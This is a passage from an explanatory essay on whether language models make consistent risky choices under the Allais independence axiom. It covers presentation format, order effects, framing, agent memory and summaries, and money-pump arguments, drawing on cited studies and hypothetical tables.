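These results show that a model can contradict itself with both problems in its context window. The experiments didn't test the problems in separate conversations, so they can't show whether it would have done so more often there. The instruction to treat the scenarios as separate may also have discouraged the models from comparing the two problems. The reversal over gains and losses does not violate the independence axiom if the chooser cares about changes in wealth instead of final wealth. The four models are several generations old.

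In an earlier pilot, *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2*, Tang and Kejriwal (2023) told ChatGPT that they preferred a watch to an egg and asked which of two bets to take. Each bet offered a 50 percent chance of a computer and a 50 percent chance of a second prize, which was the watch in one bet and the egg in the other. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch. When they said in the next message that they preferred the egg, it recommended the bet with the egg. The independence axiom requires both answers, but ChatGPT was applying a preference supplied in the prompt, and the evidence consists of two replies.

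### How many questions share a context

Same-prompt and two-turn presentation can have different effects, and seeing more questions at once does not always help. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide 100 points between two accounts, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out. Each model made 25 decisions at varying exchange rates, either one per turn with the earlier dialogue in view or all in a single prompt. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

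Consistency was scored from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits all 25 decisions, and the lower the score, the more the budgets would have to shrink before one did. When the decisions were presented turn by turn, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000, Qwen2.5 0.980 and Llama 3.1 0.953. Putting all 25 decisions into one prompt made Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 significantly less consistent and did not affect GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

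Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and 25 decisions in one reply may have been too many for them. An Allais pair requires only two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could not have scored higher in any format. The test is also more lenient than an Allais pair, since a chooser can score 1 and still violate independence. Every version of the experiment by Wang and colleagues put earlier questions in the context, so none is equivalent to separate presentation.

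*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* compares separate and joint presentation of sums of money. Besides the choices described in the previous section, it asked models to rate how winning or losing sums between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the sums in separate prompts, one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, or all together in a list. The fitted curves imply that a sum ten times as large multiplied the rating by about 1.5 in separate prompts, between 2 and 4 with earlier ratings in view, and between 7 and 10 in the list.

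The effect of presentation is very large, and the order of the three conditions is what we would expect if models compare whatever is in the context. The list also changed the form of the reply, so the middle condition is cleaner evidence that comparison matters. In that condition, ratings rose almost in proportion to the money in some runs and barely rose in other runs of the same model, perhaps because the first few ratings in each run set the scale for the rest.

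Choices between gambles changed much less. The weight on losses relative to gains, estimated from choices, stayed between 1.07 and 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and between 1.005 and 1.04 for GPT-5 nano. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* suggests this is because a choice always involves comparing outcomes, while a rating in a separate prompt involves only one. An Allais problem also contains two options even when shown alone, so adding the second problem provides a less important comparison than the one missing from the isolated ratings. The shift in ratings is therefore a poor guide to the size of any shift in Allais choices.

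In a version about buying stocks, each model also answered 45 gambles in one list, writing 1 to buy and 0 to decline. Both models chose the option with the higher average almost every time, so neither was just repeating a digit. However, Kimi K2.5's choices varied noticeably when its earlier ratings of feelings were in the context, which suggests that extra text can also lead a model away from a calculation it would otherwise follow.

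### Choosing for a person who reverses

Only one experiment has put real Allais-type problems in a shared context, and it had a different aim. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices between lotteries. Six of these choices came from two families of linked problems, in which a person could show an Allais reversal or the opposite reversal. Each person also wrote instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on, then received either the 13 choices or the instructions, and chose for that person in 13 new problems of the same kinds.

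When the agent chose, its context contained both halves of earlier Allais pairs and one person's answers to them. On the new Allais-type problems, it made the same choice as the person 70 percent of the time when given the earlier choices and 66 percent when given the instructions. Across all the new problems, the rates were 74 and 71 percent, compared with 65 percent for an agent given no information about the person.

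A good agent in this experiment reproduces a person's reversals, so a high score doesn't show whether the model's own answers obey independence. The main text doesn't specify whether the 13 new problems were presented to the model together or one at a time. Still, the experiment shows that a current model adjusts its choices to earlier choices in the context. The agent's choices agreed 80 percent of the time with a standard expected-utility model fitted to the same person, and its match rate was 2.6 points lower for each further reversal among the person's first 13 choices. The agent may mostly have inferred the person's general level of caution from those earlier choices, which works best for people who don't reverse.

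### Which of the two answers can change

When a model sees the problems in two turns, comparing them can change only its second answer, so understanding the problems better can make it contradict itself more often. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble 80 percent of the time in Problem 1 and 30 percent of the time in Problem 2 when it sees each problem separately, but chooses the riskier gamble whenever it can compare them. In a single prompt, it chooses the riskier gamble twice and never contradicts itself. In two turns, with Problem 1 first, it chooses the safer gamble in 80 percent of conversations before it sees Problem 2, then always chooses the riskier one. This produces an Allais reversal in 80 percent of conversations. In separate conversations, its answers would disagree only 62 percent of the time.

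The opposite can happen too, with contradictions disappearing although the model has understood nothing. Suppose the same model always matches its second answer to its first:

| Order in two-turn presentation | Safer gamble twice | Riskier gamble twice | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 first | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Problem 2 first | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Both orders, pooled equally | 55% | 45% | 0% |

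Every conversation is consistent, so a researcher who randomised the order and pooled the results would find the same safe rate, 55 percent, in both problems and no reversals. But the 50-point difference between the problems remains as a difference between the two orders. Of the users who ask about Problem 1 first, 80 percent get cautious advice on both problems, compared with 30 percent of those who ask about Problem 2 first.

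Looking at the first answers alone would reveal this. If a two-turn experiment uses both orders and its opening messages match those of separate presentation, its first answers also serve as a separate-presentation experiment, and the gap between the first answers to the two problems is p − q. Same-prompt presentation doesn't provide this comparison.

A strong order effect does not prove that the model is copying mechanically. A model could produce the same table of results by identifying exactly how the problems are related, treating its first answer as settled, and choosing the second to fit.

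### Four reasons why the answers might match

The model may have noticed the structure that the problems share, or it may be repeating the kind of answer it gave before. It may be repeating only the letter, or continuing a calculation that it began in the first problem. These explanations predict different things when a researcher changes the letters, the order or the first problem. The next table shows how often the answers would disagree in two-turn presentation, again with separate safe rates of 80 and 30 percent, if each explanation held in its purest form:

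| What links the answers | Problem 1 first, safer gambles share a letter | Problem 1 first, safer gambles have different letters | Problem 2 first, safer gambles share a letter | Would an unrelated first gamble have a similar influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 62% | 62% | No |
| Shared structure, with the second answer chosen to fit the first | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Repeating the kind of answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
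| Repeating the letter | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Carrying over a calculation | 56% | 56% | 6% | Yes, if the first answer contained a calculation |

A quick test is likely to list the safer gamble as option A in both problems and so produce the first column, which would not separate the first three explanations. Separating all four requires the additional conditions described earlier for a decisive experiment.

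**Shared structure.** A model that uses the shared structure should keep linking its answers when the letters or wording change, but stop when the two gambles are unrelated. Noticing what the options share is not enough, as another test by Tang and Kejriwal illustrates. They told ChatGPT that they preferred bet A to bet B and bet B to bet C, where all three included a 50 percent chance of a computer. When asked about A and C, ChatGPT replied that they had no preference because both offered the computer. It should have cancelled the shared outcome, but it based its answer on that outcome instead.

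Recognising the puzzle from a textbook may not help either. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, one version of the prompt told the models to act as rational investors. Another added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and a warning to avoid the mistakes described there. On three questions about gambles, the summary lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points across twelve models and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20 points. If seeing both Allais problems leads a model to draw on the literature, it could make the model reproduce the Allais reversal.

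A model may repeat the kind of answer it gave to the first problem because text tends to continue as it began, as when a list that begins with cautious choices continues with cautious choices. It may also be inferring what the chooser is like. A transcript in which the speaker has just taken a guaranteed sum is evidence that the speaker is cautious, and the agents in the experiment by Ellis and Huang used this kind of evidence. Models seem to differ in how much weight they give it. When a person's earlier choices and written instructions pointed to different answers, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent.

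The older models did not generally repeat their first answer. In the pair about gains and losses, the certain option was B in both scenarios. Three of the four models answered B and then A in every run, changing both the letter and the kind of option, from certain to risky. Llama 3 70B answered B twice, which is consistent with understanding the problem, repeating the letter or the kind of option, or being cautious.

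A model that repeats its letter from Problem 1 in Problem 2 always chooses consistently if the safer gamble has the same letter in both, and never does if the letters differ. Randomising the letters averages these two cases. In the example, the disagreement rate would fall from 62 to 50 percent, and the safe rate in Problem 2 would rise from 30 to 50 percent, cutting the gap between the problems from 50 points to 30. The model would appear modestly more consistent even though it had ignored the second problem. To detect this, the researcher has to report the results separately for matching and different letters.

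Repeating a letter is also different from favouring one. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) uses the term "position lock" in its work on forced choices, and Buchanan and Foster found that some models nearly always picked the same letter when choosing between identical portfolios. A model that always answers A would do so in separate conversations too, so its answers would show no effect of joint presentation.

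**Carrying over a calculation.** A model that has just worked out two average payouts is likely to do the same for the next problem. In the standard pair, the riskier gamble has the higher average in both problems, so repeating the calculation favors the riskier gamble. The figures in the table assume that every riskier first answer came from a calculation, which the model then repeats, and that a safer first answer doesn't affect the second. With Problem 1 first, only 20 percent of conversations begin with a calculation, and the opposite reversals disappear while all the Allais reversals remain. With Problem 2 first, 70 percent do, and disagreement falls to 6 percent.

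This influence should be weaker if the interface discards the reasoning after the first turn, because a bare letter leaves no calculation to continue.

Joint presentation of the standard pair does little to help models that calculate the averages anyway. It could have a larger effect on the pair with equal averages, described in the previous section. A model that broke the tie in Problem 1 by taking the certain sum needs another way to decide Problem 2 in a fresh conversation, but in the same conversation it can rely on its first answer.

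## How stable are a model's risk preferences across separate conversations?

A model given the second Allais problem in a new conversation cannot refer to its answer to the first. It can still choose consistently, but only if something the two conversations share leads it to the same kind of choice. The same is true when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task with tools and little supervision. The two problems may appear in different episodes, each of which is a complete run from a fresh start.

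### What conversations and episodes share

Separate conversations with the same version of a model use the same weights. These fix how often the model chooses the safe option in each problem, but the two rates can differ. If training has produced a habit of taking the higher average payout, the answers to the two problems will agree, but if it has produced a preference for guaranteed sums, the model will repeatedly show the Allais reversal.

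Conversations often also share a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's first message. Such instructions make the answers consistent if they determine the choice in both problems. A model told to value each prize at its square root and maximise the expected value would take the safer gamble in both of Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problems. A model told to take a guaranteed sum when one is available would do so in Problem 1, but the instruction doesn't cover Problem 2, which offers no guaranteed sum.

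A vague instruction to be careful can make a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose the instruction raises the log-odds of choosing the safer gamble by 2 in both problems. Safe rates of 80 and 30 percent would rise to 97 and 76 percent, and the chance that separate answers to the two problems disagree would fall from 62 to 26 percent. The difference in log-odds between the problems would still be 2.2. The gap in safe rates shrinks only because the first rate has little room to rise.

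*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a paper on agents that stray from their assigned goals, warns that minor changes to a system prompt can cause consistent differences in behaviour. Two products that use the same model with different system prompts may therefore give different advice about the same gamble.

A fresh conversation lacks the earlier choice and the reasons for it, unless the software stores them somewhere and brings them back.

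### Caution that carries over between tasks

Models seem to have fairly stable levels of caution. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through a grid with hidden wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed treatment, and dividing money among three assets of differing volatility. In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed in one of five categories from cautious to aggressive. With both measures, the researchers could tell whether an aggressive decision reflected a low estimate of the danger or a willingness to accept it.

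Sun and colleagues repeated identical conditions 30 times, clearing the model's memory between runs. They measured how often a model made its most common decision when it perceived a similar level of danger. Across the three tasks, this rate averaged 99.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 88 percent for GPT-5.2 and 80 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate on the medical task was only 66 percent.

Researchers ran each model 100 times per task under varying conditions and ranked the models by overall caution. Five of the six models came in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive model in the drone task but the most cautious in medicine and finance.

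The main result depends on leaving out Grok 4. Without it, Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1.00, the maximum (p = 0.017). For all six models, the published ranks give a W of about 0.62, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. Because there are so few models, the ranking is only suggestive evidence of a general trait, and Grok 4 clearly doesn't fit the pattern.

### Why stable caution doesn't guarantee consistency

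None of the three tasks contained linked lotteries, so the experiment could not detect a violation of independence. A model that always chooses the certain 2,400 in Problem 1 and the lottery with the larger prize in Problem 2 makes perfectly repeatable choices, but they form an Allais reversal every time.

Average caution doesn't help either. These three hypothetical models choose the safer gamble equally often overall:

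| Model | Safe rate, Problem 1 | Safe rate, Problem 2 | Average safe rate | Disagreement between separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice rates in both | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Moderate Allais effect | 80% | 30% | 55% | 62% |
| Strong Allais effect | 100% | 10% | 55% | 90% |

The ranking of models by caution can also be stable even if every model violates expected utility theory. If one model chooses the safer option 90 percent of the time in the first problem and 40 percent in the second, and another does so 70 and 20 percent of the time, the first model is more cautious in both problems, but both models show a 50-point gap.

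The independence axiom is about how choices change when a shared outcome changes, so a model's response to changes in the problem is more relevant than its average caution. Sun and colleagues measured how sharply decisions responded to perceived danger, and the order of the models on this measure varied from task to task. They suggest that this was partly because the decision categories meant different things in each task. The variation is a reason not to assume that every part of a model's attitude to risk is as stable as its average caution, although the measure does not test independence.

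A model whose caution varies does not necessarily violate the axiom. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the discount Claude Opus 5 would accept for a sure sum instead of an even-odds gamble rose from about 5 to 15 percent as the gamble's average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million. A single utility function can produce this if it flattens quickly enough at large sums. A model may also take more risk with money than with patients without violating the axiom, because expected utility lets it value the two kinds of outcome differently.

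### When the description changes the choice

A model that changes its answer when only the description changes is harder to excuse. If two texts describe the same gambles, with the same consequences, expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. Allais's defence of his own choices doesn't cover this case, because he was responding to a difference in the gambles.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London reports large effects of wording in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*. The models he tested faced decisions in business, sport and international crises, and every scenario offered options with the same average payoff. Typically, one option gave half a point for certain, another gave a 50 percent chance of one point, and the riskiest gave a 25 percent chance of two points. Each model answered each version 25 times.

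In a championship game, the models took the certain option 89 percent of the time when the score was tied, and the riskiest option 86 percent of the time when their team was 15 points behind. In a story about changing careers, they were instead more cautious when their prospects were worse, taking the certain option 87 percent of the time when their industry was declining and 42 percent when new fields were opening up.

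These changes alter the situation as well as the wording. A coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left gains almost nothing from half a point, so gambling makes sense even though the average number of points is the same. Payne's results show that a model's caution depends on the situation, as a sensible adviser's should, but they don't show how much of the change in caution was unjustified.

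Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the bare mathematics without the stories. They rated the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. When he made them choose, they picked the certain option in all 399 valid answers. This tendency to break ties in favor of certainty could cause reversals in the Allais pair with equal averages.

The models in that research are now old, and the story around a gamble affects some newer ones less. Mikaelson and colleagues compared each model's choices in bare numerical gambles with its choices in gambles that included a beneficiary, a reward or a realistic setting. The additions clearly shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 conditions and GPT-5.6 Sol's in only one, an investment decision for a pension fund. Claude Opus 5 was still sensitive to context and became more cautious in nine of 13 realistic stories.

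A model's choices can also differ between separate calls when the rules are meant to be the same. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote for A or B in an imaginary poll of humanity. Anyone who votes A survives, while anyone who votes B survives only if B wins a majority. One version of the prompt began by stating that the model would survive if it chose A. The other described what would happen to everyone if each option won a majority.

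Each model answered each wording 20 times, each time in a new session with no memory and no system prompt. The models chose B in 70 of 1,640 answers (4.3 percent) under the first wording and in 1,128 (68.8 percent) under the second. These totals include refusals and unusable replies, and excluding them widens the gap to 4.5 versus 76.5 percent. The share of answers choosing B changed by only 10 percentage points for DeepSeek's models, while Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it.

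This does not test independence either, since the poll gives no probabilities. The best vote depends on how others vote, and a model could reasonably expect more people to choose B when the wording emphasizes the chance of saving everyone. The two versions also leave some outcomes implicit and treat an exact tie differently. Still, a shift this large suggests that wording could also affect comparisons between separate Allais answers. If one user describes a gamble by its chance of winning and another by its chance of getting nothing, the model may advise them differently for reasons unrelated to the independence axiom.

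Other questions in the context can also affect a choice. Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a 20-token gamble and each of 11 sure amounts, with the choices presented either all in one context or each in a separate one. Claude Opus 5's point of indifference differed by 1.46 tokens between the two formats, a large shift for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The indifference points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 were the same in both formats.

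Among tests of current models, this comparison is the closest to the separate and same-prompt conditions of an Allais experiment. For three of the four models, it made no difference whether the choices appeared in separate conversations or in the same prompt, probably because these models calculated the gamble's average payoff each time. But the comparison did not test the independence axiom, because the gamble always had even odds and only the sure amount changed.

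### Memory and handed-over summaries

Stored memory can bring part of an earlier conversation into a new one. Let m be the stored text that the software adds to the context before Problem 2. The probability of the second answer is then:

P(a₂ | m, x₂)

If the stored note m is empty, the two problems are presented separately. If m contains Problem 1 and the model's answer in full, the setup is close to two-turn presentation. Most stored notes fall between these two cases, so memory is a partial form of joint presentation.

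The content of the note matters a great deal. Suppose a model took the certain 2,400 in Problem 1. A note that it "chose the safer option" may lead it to do so again, whatever the next gamble is. A note that it "chose the safer option because the money was guaranteed" gives it no reason to do so in Problem 2, and may even encourage a reversal. The note would settle Problem 2 if it recorded that the model values an extra 100 on top of 2,400 less than one thirty-third as much as the 2,400, because under expected utility that judgement favours the safer gamble in both problems.

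Agents also need notes within a single episode when the work outgrows the context window. The software then replaces most of the history with a summary, a step called compaction. *RECAP* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, includes a prompt telling the model to write a summary for another agent, covering "key decisions made", constraints, and what remains to be done. The prompt has no explicit request for the reasons behind the decisions. The next context contains the original task, the summary and the latest action with its result, but nothing else from the history. An agent that met Problem 1 early in a long task could therefore reach Problem 2 with only a short record of its choice, or none.

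Other designs preserve more. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, stores each decision with its rationale and sources. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) describes a system that starts each new agent with an empty context but gives it a digest of earlier findings and access to an archive of logs and results. Such an agent could look up an earlier gamble if it recognised that the current choice was related and decided to search the archive.

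Summaries can also fail outright. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), 98.3 percent of full-summary attempts failed because the requested summary length did not match the context limit. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated work they had already done, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Agents that lose this much of their history would probably also lose their reasons for turning down a gamble.

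A model with its earlier choice in memory may still choose inconsistently. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. Applying an earlier Allais choice is harder because the model has to work out what a decision about a guaranteed prize implies for a choice between two unlikely prizes.

There is better evidence that a model's visible earlier answer influences its response when the question is repeated. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's small Gemma 3 12B model to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options. They then showed it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked it to choose again. They left its original answer in the conversation in some runs and replaced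 it with "xx" in others.

Across 2,000 questions in a study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its original answer and 32.5 percent when it could not. When it could see the original and received no opposing advice, it never changed its answer. A stored record of an Allais choice could have a similar effect, but the study repeated the same factual question, while the two questions in an Allais pair are different.

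No published experiment from 2026 appears to have tested whether memory or a handed-over summary makes a model's later risky choices, including Allais choices, agree with its earlier ones. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes that research on handovers measures cost or task completion, while memory benchmarks measure how well agents recall facts. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) goes beyond recall, using one test of whether a model applies a user's stored preference when it should and another of whether it applies one when it shouldn't. But these preferences belong to the user and are already in the memory, so the tests don't show whether a model stands by its own past choices.

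A suitable experiment would have an agent answer Problem 1 in one episode, write its own summary, and answer Problem 2 in the next. Some agents would receive the whole summary, some only the recorded choice, some a summary about an unrelated gamble, and some nothing. If the recorded choice made the agents' answers as consistent as the whole summary did, the agents would probably be repeating themselves. If only the whole summary made their answers more consistent, the reasons in it would explain the effect.

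## Does inconsistency across conversations or episodes matter?

An agent that makes an Allais reversal may pay twice to end up where it started. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump, and its possibility is the best-known argument that violating the independence axiom costs an agent something. Whether a language model can lose money this way depends largely on who pays the fees and what information carries over from the earlier conversation to the later one.

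### Paying twice to stand still

Suppose an agent makes the usual choices in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio pair. It prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but it prefers a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. It owns a ticket with a 25 percent chance of paying 3,000. A trader makes it two offers, each for a fee of 1:

- Before the draw, the agent can swap the ticket's prize of 3,000 for an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The ticket still comes up 25 percent of the time, so the swap leaves the agent with a 20 percent chance of 4,000 overall. It prefers this, and pays.
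- If the ticket comes up, the agent can swap its 80 percent chance of 4,000 for 3,000 for certain. It prefers this too, and pays again.

The agent now receives 3,000 in exactly the cases where its original ticket would have paid 3,000. It has lost 1 if the ticket fails and 2 if it comes up, or 1.25 on average. An agent with the opposite reversal loses money in the same way if the trader starts it on the other ticket and runs the swaps backwards.

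The fees can be substantial. A chooser who values money at face value and weights probabilities by the formula given earlier, with α = 0.65 and β = 1, values the original ticket at 871 and the swapped one at 1,024. This chooser would therefore pay up to 153 for the first swap. The chooser values the 80 percent chance of 4,000 at 2,743, and so would pay up to 257 for the second swap. A trader who charged the maximum both times would take about 217 on average from the owner of a ticket with an average payout of 750.

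Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, on the essay site Read the Sequences, uses a switch with two settings. The reader pays a penny to flip it before a die roll and another penny to flip it back afterwards. Yudkowsky concludes that departing from expected utility always leads to a loss, but the loss depends on several assumptions. The same owner has to bear both fees. The agent has to treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities, and it has to make the second choice as if the first roll had never happened. It also has to be short-sighted, because an agent that foresaw the second swap would realise that the first fee bought nothing.

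An agent that foresees its later choices faces a different problem, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the agent starts with the 20 percent chance of 4,000, in its two-stage form, and knows that it can swap to 3,000 for free if it wins the first stage. It foresees that it will accept the swap, so keeping the ticket amounts to a 25 percent chance of 3,000, which it likes less. It therefore pays a small fee at the start for a ticket that excludes the swap, although it could have had the same gamble for free by declining the swap later.

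Random variation has a different explanation from a genuine violation of independence, but it can also cost the ticket's owner money. Let p and q again be a model's safe rates in the two problems, and suppose that small fees and the wording of a swap don't change them. If the model decides each offer separately, it accepts the first with probability 1 − q and, if the ticket comes up, accepts the second with probability p. It would therefore accept both with probability p(1 − q), the rate of Allais reversals between separate answers. With safe rates of 80 and 30 percent, that is 56 percent. A model that picks at random would accept both 25 percent of the time, even though its choices show no Allais effect.

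A model that always chooses the option with the higher average payout, as GPT-4 did in all four of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, would accept the first swap and decline the second.

### Who pays both fees?

Unconnected users with separate stakes cannot lose money this way. One user may pay for the first swap on the model's advice. Another, who never owned such a ticket, may pay to replace an 80 percent chance of 4,000 with a certain 3,000. Each pays once and gets the option that the model ranks higher. Neither ends up with what they started with and less money. The model may still have advised one of them badly, but that depends on what the user wanted and can't be inferred from the conflict between the two recommendations.

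A principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) is in a different position if it splits one task over several episodes. For example, a firm might have a contract that pays 3,000 if a regulator approves a product, which has a 25 percent chance of happening. In the first episode, an agent pays to exchange the fixed sum for a share of sales, which has an 80 percent chance of being worth 4,000 if the product is approved. The regulator approves it. Some weeks later, in a fresh episode, the agent finds an offer of 3,000 for the share and pays a broker to accept it. The firm ends up with the 3,000 it would have received anyway, minus the two payments. The two counterparties need not know each other or intend to exploit the firm, and each decision looks sensible in its own log.

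The firm can pay both fees even if every model it uses satisfies the independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster found that estimates of risk preferences differed by nearly a factor of four between model families. A firm might run the first episode on a model that prefers the riskier gamble in both problems, and the second on a model that prefers the safer gamble in both. Each model has its own utility function, but together they make the two swaps. To protect the principal, the choices in both episodes have to follow the same utility function.

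Models can also be inconsistent about what one person wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay 100 for one flight and 80 for another, exchanging the second for the first should be worth 20. The judgments departed widely from any single utility function. An agent that valued the exchange at 35 could buy the second flight for 80, then pay 35 to exchange it, spending 115 on a flight it had valued at 100.

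No published experiment appears to have run a money pump on a language model using an Allais pair. The nearest results concern beliefs, where the equivalent is a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone considers fair but that guarantees them a loss. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about stocks for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. The contradictions in its forecasts allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 percent of the amount staked, and at least 1 percent in six of the 100 cases. Rounding could not explain this profit, but ordinary trading costs might well exceed it.

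Larger contradictions would allow larger losses. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of a bettor's initial wealth that a sequence of apparently fair contracts can take for certain, when the bettor's liability is limited:

Maximum sure loss = D / (1 + D)

Here D is the total variation distance between two sets of predictions that should agree, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A difference of 10 percentage points puts about 9 percent of the bettor's wealth at risk. The formula applies to conflicting probabilities, so it gives no estimate for Allais choices, where the agent may know every probability and still contradict itself.

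### Two replies to the exploitation argument

The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an early form of the argument in 1968, without any fees. In his example, a person draws a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize, while a white ball gives the person a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asked whether the choice after a white ball should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether a choice announced five minutes before the draw should differ from one made five minutes after it.

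Announcing a choice in advance is Allais's first problem if the orange prize is $1 million and his second if it is nothing. Someone who answers no to both of Raiffa's questions therefore cannot make an Allais reversal.

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, shows that the reversal requires giving up at least one of three conditions. Reduction is the assumption about two-stage gambles given above. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan one made. Consequentialism, in the sense used here, means ignoring branches of the decision that can no longer happen. Applied to the trader's two offers, Lotito's analysis gives the following results:

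| How the agent chooses | First swap | Second swap | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh each time, without looking ahead | Pays | Pays | Dynamic consistency |
| By predicting its own later choice | Declines | Does not arise | Reduction |
| By counting past risks or keeping to a plan | Pays | Declines | Consequentialism |
| By expected utility | Pays only if it prefers the riskier gamble | Declines if it arises | None |

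Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended giving up consequentialism. On his view, a risk that a person has already run is "consumed" but still relevant. When the ticket comes up, Machina's agent still counts the 75 percent chance of nothing that it has just survived. It therefore compares the same two overall gambles as before the draw, ranks them the same way, and keeps its chance of 4,000. It pays one fee and gets the gamble it wanted. If someone offered it a choice between 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of 4,000 with no earlier draw, it would take the 3,000.

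The philosopher Edward McClennen justified the same behaviour differently in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His "resolute" agent might prefer the 3,000 if it considered the second choice alone, but it treats the plan it made at the start as settling the matter. Lotito regards the two replies as substantially equivalent, although Machina makes the agent's preferences depend on past risk and McClennen relies on the agent's commitment to its plan.

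Gustafsson rejects resolute choice. He argues that if the agent prefers the 3,000 once the ticket has come up, following the plan would be irrational because the plan no longer serves the agent's ends. If the agent changes its preferences to match the plan, it avoids the loss only by abandoning the preferences it was trying to defend. If it binds itself in advance, it uses an option that the original problem did not contain and that may have its own drawbacks.

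These objections are strong against someone who agrees that only what can still happen matters. But Gustafsson lists that principle among the assumptions of his own argument, and Machina denies it. The money pump therefore shows which combinations of views can make a person lose money, but it is not enough by itself to persuade someone who thinks that risks already survived still matter.

Another of Gustafsson's assumptions applies even to models that never deal with a trader. He holds that if certain preferences would force an agent to behave irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. A philosopher who accepts this can criticise a model's reversal between two unconnected users even though neither user loses anything, but a developer who only wants to prevent losses has no reason to criticise it.

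### An episode that cannot see the plan

A model cannot use either reply in an episode without memory. Its context contains only a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. A user with no earlier ticket could have sent the same text, so the model's answer has the same probabilities whether or not there was an earlier ticket. The model therefore can't take account of an earlier risk or keep to an earlier plan.

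The first episode can fix this by leaving a note, but the two replies require different notes. McClennen's agent needs an instruction such as "keep the chance of 4,000". Machina's agent needs a description of the original ticket and of the 75 percent risk it has already run, and the model reading the note must also be inclined to take that risk into account. The instruction is easier to follow, but the description is more useful if the terms change, for instance if the later offer is 3,500 and the first episode planned only for 3,000.

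A developer could try to put the plan into the weights by training the model to decline the 3,000. But without a note, the model would then decline it for every user who sent the same text, including those who had no plan. The training would have removed the Allais reversal, and Gustafsson makes the same point about agents that revise their preferences. To keep the reversal and avoid the fees, the developer would have to train the model to look for an earlier plan before it agrees to a swap, which only works if a record of the plan exists.

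Foresight, unlike resolve, needs no memory in the later episode. If the first episode's context mentions the possible second offer, the model can predict what a fresh copy of itself would do, or the software can query a fresh copy and report the answer. The model can then keep its original ticket in the first episode. The firm can also remove the agent's permission to make the second swap. Gustafsson doubts that a person who has made a plan loses the ability to depart from it, but software permissions can remove an option completely. His point that binding oneself may have drawbacks still applies, since a ban on swaps would also block a later offer worth accepting.

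### When the gambles repeat

A principal may have an even simpler reason not to want the Allais pattern. An agent that runs a thousand episodes may face similar gambles a thousand times, and the more often it plays, the more likely the option with the higher average payout is to yield the larger total. In the first common-ratio problem, the gamble beats the certain 3,000 in 80 percent of single plays. Its total beats the certain total about 87 percent of the time over 100 independent plays, and more than 99.99 percent of the time over 1,000.

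In the second problem, the riskier gamble has the higher total over 1,000 plays about 78 percent of the time if the results of the two options are independent. A principal who bears all the results should therefore usually want the riskier gamble in both problems. Repetition matters most in the problem with the certain option, where caution had seemed most reasonable.

This reasoning holds only if the plays are independent and no early loss puts the principal out of business. If one market crash decides all 1,000 gambles, the principal still has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing.

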